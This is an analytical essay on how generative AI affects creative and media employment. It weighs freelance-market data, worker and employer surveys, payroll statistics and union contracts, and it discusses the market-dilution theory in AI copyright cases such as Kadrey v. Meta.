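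Platforms tend to present this demand as a recovery. Recruiting Headlines' *Hiring in Quality, Project Management up as Companies Address AI Quality Gaps* reports that US translation jobs on Upwork rose 29% in a single month of 2025 and sales copywriting jobs rose 12%, and attributes the increases mainly to companies adding human checks to AI work. One month's change may be ordinary variation, and writing declined over the longer series. Freelancer.com's own article *Humans Strike Back* attributes a rise in creative jobs in mid-2025 to fatigue with AI slop. Its examples are mostly video skills, such as video production, where jobs rose 9.6%. Video was also gaining share on Upwork, so growth in video jobs is weak evidence that clients were returning to writers and illustrators.

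Rajpal considers repair work a trap, because a writer who spends her days removing a chatbot's errors gets less practice at writing, and better models will need fewer corrections. Van Linda stopped taking such jobs in late 2025. Since then, some clients unhappy with their AI pictures have come to him for hand-drawn ones.

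## Evidence from workers, employers and job statistics

Freelance platforms record how many jobs clients post, but not why a client stopped posting them. Workers and managers can often describe the decision itself, although both have reasons to present it favorably. National job figures cover far more people but provide much less evidence about causes.

### Accounts from creative workers

In 2025 the journalist Brian Merchant published workers' stories in a series called "AI Killed My Job", with artists' accounts in September and copywriters' in December. Willison (2025), a blogger who follows AI, counts 12 professional copywriters in the December installment and describes all of their careers as devastated. One had hoped to provide jobs and now feels "relegated to someone who edits AI". That copywriter still has paid work, so a count of layoffs would not include this loss.

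Merchant asked for stories of harm, so all 12 copywriters in his series had been harmed. The series can show how people lose work to AI, but it can't be used to estimate how many do.

Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), a study of California's creative industries, drew on interviews with more than 20 people working in visual effects, animation, editing and software. In contrast to the earlier accounts, none of them described AI as having replaced an entire role. But people whose roles had disappeared were less likely to be working in those fields, and so less likely to be interviewed. The two sets of accounts are therefore biased in opposite directions.

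Even so, one of the Otis interviews seems to describe a lost job. A video editor said, "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore", and had instead heard about great tools to use. Whoever controlled the budget had stopped paying for an assistant and expected software to fill the gap, which is managerial substitution. The editor kept working, but the assistant who would have had the job was not there to be interviewed. Otis College concludes that AI replaces tasks and not workers, but that distinction may matter little to an assistant whose job consists of those tasks.

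In other cases workers keep their jobs but the standard for the work drops. A motion designer recalled a creative director saying that at a certain point you have to call the work good enough. The designer saw this as the biggest danger of AI.

A manager can also switch to AI and save nothing. The owner of a visual effects company described a high-profile television production that still needed 15 artists to fix what the AI had made. Their wages used up the savings, and Otis College concludes that the work would have been cheaper without AI.

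Customers sometimes prevent the switch to AI. An art director at a video game studio said the studio doesn't use AI at all, partly because fans are "pretty aggressively not into it" and partly because the tools aren't efficient enough at drawing 2D art. Fans of a game care how its art was made and can organize, while readers of a garden center's newsletter are unlikely to do either.

Another editor hides their AI use for fear of looking expendable. If many workers do this, their managers won't know how much of the work AI already does, and surveys of managers will understate that share.

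### The summer reading list with invented books

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried "Heat Index", the summer supplement whose reading list Doctorow uses as an example. King Features, a division of Hearst, had sold it to the newspapers. Only five of the 15 recommended books existed, according to NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*.

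The supplement looks like a simple case of AI taking journalists' work, but the order of events suggests otherwise.

| Date | What happened at the *Sun-Times* |
|---|---|
| Before September 2024 | The paper is already buying special sections from King Features. |
| September 2024 | Melissa Bell becomes chief executive of its parent, Chicago Public Media, and soon approves continuing the practice. |
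| March 2025 | The paper announces that 20% of its staff have accepted buyouts. |
| May 18, 2025 | The paper publishes "Heat Index", partly written with ChatGPT. |

The *Sun-Times* had therefore decided to fill pages with bought-in material before it cut staff, and it cut staff before this AI-written copy appeared. Bell later explained why she had continued the sections with the words "Let's not sacrifice any revenue". Telander, a sports columnist who had left in the buyouts after 30 years at the paper, quotes these words with dismay in *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism*. He argues that the paper's own employees would once have produced such a section. Belshaw, in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, quotes Bell's apology, in which Bell accepts that people made the choices at every step.

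Of those people, only the freelancer, Marco Buscaglia, seems to have chosen AI. He had not disclosed it, and using it broke King Features' policy, according to Mediaite's *Chicago Sun-Times Apologizes to Readers for AI-Created Summer Reading List*. The case isn't managerial substitution, because nobody who paid for the work chose AI.

The people who paid for the work set the conditions that made AI attractive. In *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (Beres and Warzel, 2025), Buscaglia says he had seen freelance rates as low as $15 for 500 words, and that he wrote at night after a day job editing for AT&T. At that rate, a 500-word article pays $5 an hour if it takes three hours to research and write, and $30 an hour if a chatbot's draft cuts the time to half an hour. Buscaglia did not say that King Features paid him this little, but a writer facing such rates has a strong reason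 to stop checking the chatbot's drafts.

Nobody else checked the work either. Buscaglia said that King Features accepted his first draft without substantive changes. The *Sun-Times* had never reviewed the sections it bought from King Features because it assumed that a newspaper publisher would have edited them, according to 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*. King Features then fired Buscaglia (Fortune, 2025), and the *Sun-Times* promised to review such material in future.

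Without chatbots, the *Sun-Times* would probably have published a supplement from the same supplier, but with real books in it. AI made the result worse, but it is unlikely to have taken work from the paper's staff. In a statement quoted in *Sun-Times in AI flap* (Miller, 2025), the union objected to the AI and also raised the "union's jurisdiction", the work that a contract reserves for union members, because outsiders had produced more than 60 pages.

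### Cuts made in expectation of AI

Executives often say they have cut jobs because of what AI may soon be able to do, according to a survey discussed in Davenport and Srinivasan's *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the survey polled more than 1,000 executives around the world in December 2025, and that they had based the vast majority of their AI-related changes on the technology's expected potential. HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* reports that in May 2026 Davenport and Srinivasan warned employers against making such cuts before AI had proved its value.

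This fits Doctorow's argument that bosses fire people because of a sales pitch, but it could also fit a reasonable forecast. A publisher that expects an AI system to do most of a copywriter's job well enough in a year may decide not to replace a copywriter who leaves today, and manage with weaker copy until then. Models have improved so quickly that some of these forecasts will have been right. The survey can't separate good forecasts from bad ones because it covered only reasons, not results.

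The available evidence does not show that employers benefit from cutting staff. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, according to Angelo (2026). About 80% reported workforce reductions, but these were not associated with higher returns. Mark Ma, writing in Fortune (2026) about research with colleagues, argues that layoffs made in the name of AI are self-defeating because they turn the remaining employees against the technology, and employees' attitude to AI is one of the strongest predictors of whether it makes a firm more productive.

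Some of these layoffs may have had little to do with AI. Tom's Hardware reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, uses the term "AI washing" when companies blame AI for cuts they might have made anyway. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. In February 2026, Fortune attributed two of the year's largest rounds of layoffs so far, 14,000 jobs at Amazon and 1,700 at the chip equipment maker ASML, to ordinary cost-cutting.

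AI washing, in which a company claims that AI replaced workers when it didn't, is probably less common in the creative industries than in industries such as software. Politano notes that media firms avoid talking about their use of AI because they fear a public backlash and want to protect their copyrights. A film studio therefore has reason to keep quiet even when AI has replaced workers. General surveys of executives could exaggerate AI's effect on jobs overall and still miss much of its effect on illustrators and writers.

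### Employers who changed their minds

Many employers say they regret replacing workers. Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), a Chinese article on bosses who regret AI layoffs, reports a survey by the outplacement company Careerminds of 600 human resources staff who had been involved in layoffs over the previous year. More than three quarters said their company had cut jobs because of AI or similar technology. In 54.6% of companies the cuts had not been worthwhile, because AI needed more human supervision than expected. Only 8.4% said the restructuring had fully met expectations and they would do it the same way again.

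Companies that regretted cutting jobs did not always refill them. Among companies that had made AI-related cuts, 35.6% had since refilled more than half of the jobs, and 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and a half. If every company had cut the same number of jobs, between 26% and 60% of the jobs would have been refilled, leaving at least 40% unfilled.

Other surveys give lower figures. Orgvue, which makes workforce-planning software, found that 32% of organizations that had cut jobs in the hope of AI savings later had to rehire, according to HR Tech Edge's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. The research firm Forrester says that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that Forrester expects half of these layoffs to be quietly reversed, with some of the work going offshore or to lower-paid workers. Huxiu describes one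 employee who returned six weeks after an AI layoff at 40% less pay.

A survey of workers is harder to interpret. SHL, which sells tests for assessing job candidates, commissioned an online survey of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain. Hong (2026), in *'AI rebounding'*, reports that nearly 20% of American workers replaced by AI had been asked to come back. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) gives the same figure as a share of all the American workers surveyed. That would mean almost 200 of the 1,029 Americans surveyed had lost a job to AI and then been invited back, which is hard to believe. Hong's version is more plausible, but the survey included only people with jobs, so it left out anyone replaced by AI who was still out of work.

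Careerminds, Orgvue and SHL sell services to employers who are reorganizing or hiring, so they benefit when employers worry about making mistakes. Individual companies' experiences are better evidence. In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 people. Little more than a year later its chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far, and the company began recruiting people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI service, but reversed the plan when calls to human staff rose.

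These failures were easy to see because the bank could count the calls. A magazine editor doesn't have a count of the readers put off by AI pictures, so customer service is a poor guide to how many creative jobs will return.

Clients who go back to freelancers don't formally rehire anyone, so surveys of human resources departments won't record the change. For example, a garden center owner who tires of odd-looking tomato plants in AI images may call his old illustrator or find a cheaper one.

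### What surveys of creative workers can measure

The Association of Illustrators' finding that almost half of UK illustrators had lost work to AI addresses the question much more directly than any survey of executives. But the results of such surveys depend on who replies. Suppose 20% of illustrators have lost work to AI, and they are three times as likely as the others to answer a survey about it. About 43% of replies would then report a loss, more than double the true share. There is no evidence that this happened in the illustrators' survey, but the example shows why the response rate matters.

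Surveys can also understate the harm, because illustrators who have given up the profession are unlikely to receive the questionnaire.

The wording of survey questions matters too. An illustrator can say she has lost work to AI only if she knows why a client stopped calling, and most clients don't explain. She may blame AI when the client has closed down, or a slow year when the client has subscribed to an image generator. Asking how many commissions she had last year and the year before, and what they paid, would avoid this guesswork. Comparing illustrators' answers with those of creative workers whom AI can't easily replace would then come close to a difference-in-differences analysis.

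The small studies of freelancers in Bangladesh and Nairobi are more useful for explaining how fees fall than for estimating how many people are affected.

### More than 200,000 lost jobs

Politano counts more than 200,000 creative jobs lost in the United States over four years, about 50,000 of them in the past year. He calls this one of the worst periods for media employment in the country's modern history, comparable only to the recessions of 2001 and 2008. Film and sound recording account for nearly half of the losses, and written publishing for more than 70,000.

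Gioino (2026) reports in *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout* that *Fortune* separately counted about 189,000 jobs lost in film and sound recording, broadcasting and streaming, and publishing. Richard Florida, the urbanist who coined the term "creative class", told her he wasn't sure Politano's numbers were right, but the two counts are close enough to suggest that the decline is real. The counts differ more for publishing, where *Fortune* found a loss of about 40,000 jobs between 2022 and 2025.

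Both counts use official payroll statistics, which leave out the self-employed and so miss most of the illustrators, copywriters and novelists whom AI threatens most directly. The film industry's payrolls also include drivers, carpenters and caterers, whose work an image generator can't do.

Several other changes could have caused the losses.

| Possible cause | What it would explain | What it would not explain |
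|---|---|---|
| End of the streaming boom | Fewer productions, and film jobs falling from late 2022 | Losses in publishing and graphic design |
| Strikes by writers and actors in 2023 | A sharp fall in 2023 | A decline that continued into 2026 |
| Production moving abroad | Losses in American film and television | Losses in publishing |
| Advertising moving to digital platforms | Losses in broadcasting, newspapers and agencies | The depth of the fall in film |
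| Higher interest rates | Cuts at studios that had borrowed to grow | Growth in live entertainment, which also needs finance |

In film, it is hard to separate AI's effect on jobs from other causes. Employment in film and television production peaked at 289,100 in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and has since fallen by more than a third. Otis College attributes much of the decline to the end of "Peak TV", when streaming companies that had competed to make new shows cut their budgets after heavy losses. In Los Angeles, days of filming fell from 36,792 in 2022 to 19,694 in 2025, a drop of 46%. Filming would probably not have fallen that far if studios had mainly replaced people with AI while making as many shows as before. The drop suggests they were filming less, or elsewhere.

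Politano acknowledges that publishing has been losing newspaper and magazine jobs for decades. Without film and publishing, only about 30,000 to 40,000 of the lost jobs remain, in fields such as broadcasting, streaming and graphic design, where he considers the downturn unusual. AI could have caused only some of these losses, but it could also have added to those in film and publishing, so this figure is not an upper limit on the jobs lost to AI.

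### Live entertainment as a comparison group

Politano's main argument for AI's influence is that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. *Fortune* also reports growth in live entertainment, with about 67,000 jobs added in performing arts and spectator sports over the same four years. AI can generate images but can't perform live, so live entertainment serves as a rough control group.

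The comparison makes a general recession, or households having less to spend on leisure, a less likely explanation, since either should have hurt concerts as well as films. It can't rule out causes that affect only screens and print, such as the end of Peak TV, the move of advertising online, or viewers' preference for YouTube. Some theaters and stadiums may also still have been rehiring in 2022 after the pandemic, which would exaggerate the contrast.

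AI use by industry fits Politano's division only loosely. In a US Census Bureau survey cited by Otis College, 46% of publishing firms and 43% of film and sound firms used AI in some part of their business, compared with about a fifth of firms in performing arts and sports. However, several production studios told interviewers that they used AI mainly for email, billing and dealing with suppliers.

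Job numbers by occupation are a more direct test, because an industry that replaced people with AI should lose writers and designers before it loses electricians. Otis College ranked jobs by their "exposure" to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or help with. Within the arts, Gallup's exposure scores range from about 0.70 for music directors and composers and 0.54 for special effects artists and animators to 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers. On three different measures, Otis College found that the most exposed quarter of creative jobs had grown faster than the rest of the economy since 2022. Writers and artists had gained jobs, while actors and dancers had lost them.

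This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline, and it seems to contradict Politano. The results differ partly because he counted industries and Otis College counted occupations. A live entertainment company also employs ticket sellers and stadium staff, and an actor may work in film instead. The occupational data come from a household survey that includes the self-employed, so a designer who lost a staff job and now takes occasional commissions still counts as a working designer. Employment can therefore hold steady while pay falls. The exposed group also includes software developers, a large occupation whose growth could hide losses among illustrators.

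Otis College goes further and states that AI is not responsible for California's loss of about 114,000 creative jobs. It relies on shift-share analysis, which splits a state's job losses into national, industry and state-specific parts. Suppose a state has 1,000 film jobs and loses 300 while jobs across the national economy grow by 2%. Keeping pace would have added 20 jobs, so the state is 320 short. If film jobs nationwide fell by 15%, the industry's decline relative to the whole economy accounts for 170 of the 320. The other 150 are specific to the state.

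About half of California's losses were specific to the state, and these were no worse in the industries most exposed to AI. That is good evidence that AI did not cause California to fall behind other states. But if AI eliminated film or publishing jobs nationwide, those losses would fall in the half attributed to the industry, where the method can't separate them from the effects of Peak TV. Otis College thanks Florida for supporting the project, so his doubts about Politano's figures are not entirely independent of it.

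Together, the national figures are compatible with AI having caused anything from a small share to a substantial minority of the losses. They are even less useful for distinguishing market flooding from managerial substitution. Politano notes that films and television are losing viewing time to user-made videos, which are increasingly made with AI, so market flooding may account for some of the lost film jobs.

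### Contract terms that limit substitution

Contracts can limit managerial substitution even before anyone has measured it. The best-known limits are in the agreement that the Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, won in September 2023 after a strike of almost five months.

Under that agreement, AI can't count as a writer. A studio can't require a writer to use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent. The studio must also tell writers when material it gives them came from AI.

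Under the agreement's most important term, an AI draft does not count as existing material when a studio works out a writer's pay or credit. Suppose a studio would pay $100,000 for an original script and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the agreement, it could generate a clumsy script and hire a writer to fix it at the lower rate, saving $60,000. Under the agreement, it has to treat her as the original writer and pay the full $100,000. Translators and freelance copywriters who correct machine drafts have no such rule.

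The agreement also set minimum numbers of writers for many television series, depending on the number of episodes. This limits substitution however good the software is, because a producer can't replace most of the writers with a chatbot and keep one to supervise it. The minimums especially protect junior writers, who are the most likely to lose their jobs when budgets shrink.

These terms give writers what Otis College calls "a formal veto over certain forms of AI adoption". They can't make a studio commission more shows, so the continued fall in film jobs doesn't show that they failed. They also don't affect outlets beyond the union's reach, such as a YouTube channel that generates its scripts or a magazine that stops paying for illustrations. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won separate terms in 2023 that require studios to get performers' consent and pay them before using digital copies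 of them.

Some European agreements give workers information rather than a veto. Huxiu reports that the insurer AXA has signed a charter under which it reports on its AI projects every six months, and that the Danish cleaning platform Hilfr has agreed with a union to explain how much weight its AI has in assessing workers. Such terms would have helped the video editor's missing assistant only if someone who learned of the plan could have objected to it.

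The writers' agreement ran until May 1, 2026, and the actors' until June 30, so the AI terms were up for renewal that year. The unions entered bargaining with less leverage than in 2023 because studios were making fewer shows, so a strike would cost them less. AI writing had also improved greatly since then, so studios would gain more by breaking the rule on pay for rewriting. That made the rule more valuable to writers and gave studios more reason to resist it.

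## Market flooding in the courts and in history

Union contracts offer little protection against market flooding, and authors worried about it have instead sued AI companies for copying their books to train models. American copyright law gives authors control over copying so that they can earn money from their work and have an incentive to create more. The fair use defense excuses some unauthorized copying, but courts consider whether the copying harms the market for the original, because such harm would weaken that incentive.

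### The dilution theory in Kadrey v. Meta

Thirteen authors, most of them famous for fiction, sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate sites and using them to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the fair use question in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) on June 25. He considered three ways training could harm the market for a book.

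Experts on both sides could not get Llama to reproduce more than about 50 words of any of the authors' books. Chhabria rejected the argument that Meta's copying cost the authors license fees. He found it circular, because anyone who copies without paying avoids a fee, so the argument would count against every fair use defense.

The third possibility was market dilution. AI models can write books that share only a subject or genre with the authors' own, which doesn't infringe copyright. Chhabria reasoned that these books could still reduce the authors' sales, either because readers buy them instead or because they crowd shops so much that some human-written books go unnoticed. In earlier cases, courts had usually compared an original with a single similar work, which could do little damage of this kind, whereas a model can generate millions of works.

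He expected the harm to vary. AI books would probably not hurt sales of Agatha Christie, but they could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed". He thought news articles and gardening guides were more exposed than most novels, because their readers mainly want clear and accurate information. Among novels, he considered romances and spy stories more exposed than the classics.

The authors lost because they had hardly raised this argument. Dilution did not appear in their complaint or in their own request for judgment, and their evidence was an expert's brief discussion of articles about AI books on Amazon. Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books. Chhabria listed four questions that the authors had left unanswered:

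- Can Llama write books like these, or will it soon be able to?
- Do the AI books on sale compete with these particular authors' books, such as the comedian Sarah Silverman's memoir?
- How many sales do the AI books take?
- How much smaller would the threat be if developers could not copy the authors' books?

Chhabria ruled for Meta without a trial, but added that the question of dilution would have gone to a jury if there had been any evidence that could have persuaded one. Meta's sales figures were weak evidence about flooding in general because they covered a short period after April 2024, when AI books were less common than they are now. Most of the authors were also well known, and Chhabria's reasoning predicted little harm to well-known authors.

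### Judge Alsup and the Copyright Office

Two days earlier, in the same federal district, Judge William Alsup had ruled in Bartz v. Anthropic that training the chatbot Claude on books was fair use. He dismissed the authors' fear of displacement. According to Law360, he compared it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well "would result in an explosion of competing works".

Alsup seems to have had two objections. The legal one was that copyright does not exist to protect authors from competition. On the facts, the copyright lawyer Barbara Bruni writes in *Training on Trial*, he found the authors' theory too speculative and saw no causal link between Claude's output and harm to their books. Better research could overcome the factual objection, but no sales study will help authors if the legal one is right.

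Alsup did not excuse Anthropic's pirated copies, and the company settled those claims for $1.5 billion. The money compensates authors for piracy, not flooding.

Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren. A class of 30 might produce one novelist who publishes a book a year as an adult, while Coral Hart, a romance writer who uses AI, reportedly released more than 200 novels in one year. The comparison also leaves out the copying. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* points out that a student could not claim fair use after copying every book in a library to educate herself.

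The Office had already endorsed the dilution theory in that report, which it released in May 2025 as a "pre-publication" version. It called the subject "uncharted territory" but noted that the law refers to any "effect" on the potential market for a work. For example, it said that if thousands of AI romance novels go on sale, the human-written ones used to train the AI will probably sell fewer copies. It also described how AI works make human works harder to find and draw on the same royalty pools, so it covered three of the four channels through which flooding works. According to *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, the Office did not expect to change its conclusions in the final version. The Office's view does not bind the courts.

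### Is this just competition?

The nonprofit Authors Alliance, in *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now*, objects that the dilution theory extends copyright to ordinary competition. In a 1994 case about a parody of a pop song, the Supreme Court limited the relevant harm to market substitution, in which the new work replaces the original. The group argues that the dilution theory also counts indirect and speculative losses, and that people could use it against almost any new technology. Chhabria answers that a reader who buys an AI romance instead of a human one has substituted one for the other, even if their plots differ.

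A related objection is that copyright doesn't protect genres or styles. Anyone may write a Regency romance to compete with Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that Quinn also has no right to keep AI-assisted romances off the market if they don't copy hers.

Defenders of the theory reply that the wrong is copying the books, not producing a competing novel. A person who reads Quinn's books and writes her own has copied nothing, whereas a developer makes complete copies of vast numbers of books to build its product. Chhabria used this point to distinguish older cases in which courts had allowed competition. In those cases, video game companies had copied a console's code to learn how to make compatible games, and their games did not benefit from anyone's creative writing. A language model, however, writes better because it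 trained on well-written books.

This reply covers only the harm that the copying causes. Suppose flooding has cut a romance novelist's income from $1,000 a book to $800. If models trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright text would have cut it to $850, the unlicensed copying accounts for $50 of her $200 loss. Chhabria assumed that such models would be much worse, but he had no evidence of how many sales writers would lose because of the difference.

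The reading experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon shows that training on particular books can improve a model's writing. It does not measure the gap Chhabria asked about, because the model had already been trained on a huge amount of text, probably including copyrighted books.

The Authors Alliance also argues that dilution would be almost impossible to prove, because so many things affect a book's sales and a court would have to isolate the effect of one company's model. Isolating one model is less of a problem than it seems, because courts also ask what would happen if everyone copied in the same way. Evidence about AI books in general is therefore relevant, although Chhabria still wanted to know whether Llama could write such books.

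Techdirt's critical commentary *Two Judges, Same District, Opposite Conclusions* disputes the prediction of market flooding. It points out that Ford's Theatre in Washington has a tower of books about Abraham Lincoln, yet publishers keep bringing out new ones. It also argues that if Robert Caro's celebrated biography of Lyndon Johnson is safe, readers can evidently tell good books from slop. But readers already know Caro's name, and a crowded market makes an unknown biographer hard to find. Also, people wrote the Lincoln books, which limited how quickly the tower could grow.

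### How lawyers and judges used the theory in 2026

No known ruling in 2026 decided a case on dilution. The most important appeal, Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, concerned a simpler kind of harm. Ross had copied summaries of court decisions from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. On September 29, the Third Circuit appeals court rejected its fair use defense. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, states its view in the title of Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). But Ross's tool did not generate new works, and it competed directly with Westlaw, so the case did not depend on a flood of dissimilar works.

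The theory's main test is the combined litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. In the *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed in September, book authors argue that AI books are already flooding the market and quote Chhabria in support. Unlike the Kadrey plaintiffs, they make the displacement of human books a main argument.

Their filing came two months after Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues published their study of self-published fiction. The filing's table of authorities lists only legal sources, so it doesn't show whether the filing relies on the study. The public version also redacts AI's share of new books and refers to a separate statement of facts for the evidence. No known ruling relies on the study.

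The study would help with the second and third of Chhabria's questions, at least for genre fiction, because it tracks sales of AI-heavy books and changes in revenue per human-written book. It would not answer the other two. Its detector separates AI text from human text but does not trace a novel to OpenAI's models, and the study has no data on what would have happened if developers had not copied books.

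The plaintiffs' fame is another problem because, by Chhabria's reasoning, AI books would hurt famous writers least. Their 194 books in the case have sold hundreds of millions of copies, and the authors include George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult. The proposed class includes other authors, but the court has not yet approved the class.

Outside groups have filed 56 briefs in the case, according to Kang's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), and at least 44 of them discuss dilution. Entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee's prediction that genre novelists would worry more about losing Amazon sales as the company's models improved. The Authors Alliance, for which Kang writes, warned that a rule made for AI would end up applying beyond AI. Both sides can cite Kadrey, since authors like its reasoning and AI companies like its result. The Copyright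 Alliance (2026) argues in its brief that OpenAI and Microsoft are wrong to rely on Kadrey.

A ruling could take some time. The judge had not set a hearing date when he moved the deadline for the last main briefs to November 6, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

### What a court victory would not cover

Authors who win in court may still not stop market flooding. Chhabria noted that a developer who loses on fair use will often buy a license and continue. A model trained on licensed data can produce just as many thrillers, although its developer's costs would be higher. The fees would go to whoever owns the rights to the copied books. A new novelist whose work was not in the training data would get nothing, even though flooding probably hurts her most. The Authors Alliance expects most of the money to go to large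 publishers and other rightsholders.

This legal test does not cover managerial substitution. If the garden center's owner replaces his illustrator with an image generator, copyright gives her no claim against him for doing so. She could sue the generator's developer if it had copied her drawings, but that case would concern the market for those drawings, not her right to the next commission. A court's ruling on the dilution theory, whichever way it went, would therefore not cast doubt on her loss or help her keep the job.

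### Earlier floods of cheap work

Chhabria's prediction depends on the assumption that a flood of new works reduces what existing authors earn. Slater and Sinnreich (2025), in *What History Can Teach Us About Copyright, AI, and ‘Market Floods’*, argue that similar fears have usually proved wrong. Slater used to run information policy at Google, which has an interest in the outcome of these lawsuits.

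In the 15th century, Filippo de Strata, a friar in Venice, complained that cheap printed books were driving out good writers. But printing enlarged the audience for both new and classic writers. Publishers later feared that paperbacks would ruin hardcover authors, but paperbacks reached new readers, and successful authors sold the paperback rights. In the 1980s, Jack Valenti, who led the American film industry's trade association, compared videotape to a tidal wave. Film companies then made large profits from selling and renting tapes.

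These technologies mainly made it cheaper to copy and distribute works that already existed. Suppose a novelist earns $2 on each of 5,000 hardcovers. A paperback edition replaces 1,000 of those sales but earns her 10 cents on each of 40,000 copies, so she loses $2,000 and gains $4,000. If machine-made novels replace the same 1,000 sales, she loses $2,000 and gains nothing, because she has no share in them.

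Synthesizers and drum machines are a closer comparison, because they took over part of the work of making music. The American musicians' union feared that they would replace players. Slater and Sinnreich answer that artists used the instruments creatively and the industry kept growing. But the industry's growth does not show that the same people were paid. Session musicians' total pay can fall while spending on music rises if their share of it shrinks enough, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's account of automation. Printing likewise enlarged the market for books while ending most of the work of copying them by hand.

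Slater and Sinnreich also note that music catalogs have risen in value even though, by one estimate, more music now comes out in a day than came out in all of 1989. Their examples are famous acts such as the Red Hot Chili Peppers. The rising value of those catalogs fits Chhabria's view that well-known creators are fairly safe, but it is poor evidence about a band with no audience yet.

*The Slop Cycle*, an essay in Scientific American by the novelist Deni Ellis Béchard, compares AI slop with Grub Street, the area of London where poor writers in the early 1700s produced pamphlets, satires and sensational stories for a growing reading public. Samuel Johnson, who had earned his early living in that trade, used the street's name for shoddy work in his dictionary. Daniel Defoe, Eliza Haywood and Jonathan Swift wrote for the same market. Béchard also cites the roughly 8,000 five-cent cinemas open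 in America by 1908 and the low-budget film studios that later trained Martin Scorsese and Francis Ford Coppola.

In each of these cases, people made the cheap work. A Grub Street bookseller who wanted 200 more pamphlets had to pay someone to write them, however badly, so the flood increased demand for writers. Someone who generates 200 novels with AI doesn't need to hire a novelist. Béchard acknowledges that AI has cut the cost of making slop to almost nothing, which removes the limit that human labor placed on earlier floods.

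The cheap trades also gave beginners paid practice. Most Grub Street writers never became famous as Samuel Johnson did, but even the unsuccessful ones were paid to write. Some people who make AI videos may learn to tell stories that way, and Béchard thinks a minority of AI work is already worth keeping. But a company that generates its blog posts with AI no longer gives young copywriters their first assignments.

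Slater and Sinnreich suggest that a flood of work without human creativity could make human writing rarer and so more valuable. That may happen where buyers know what they are getting, as they do at a concert. It is less likely on Amazon, which does not tell readers which books contain AI-generated text.
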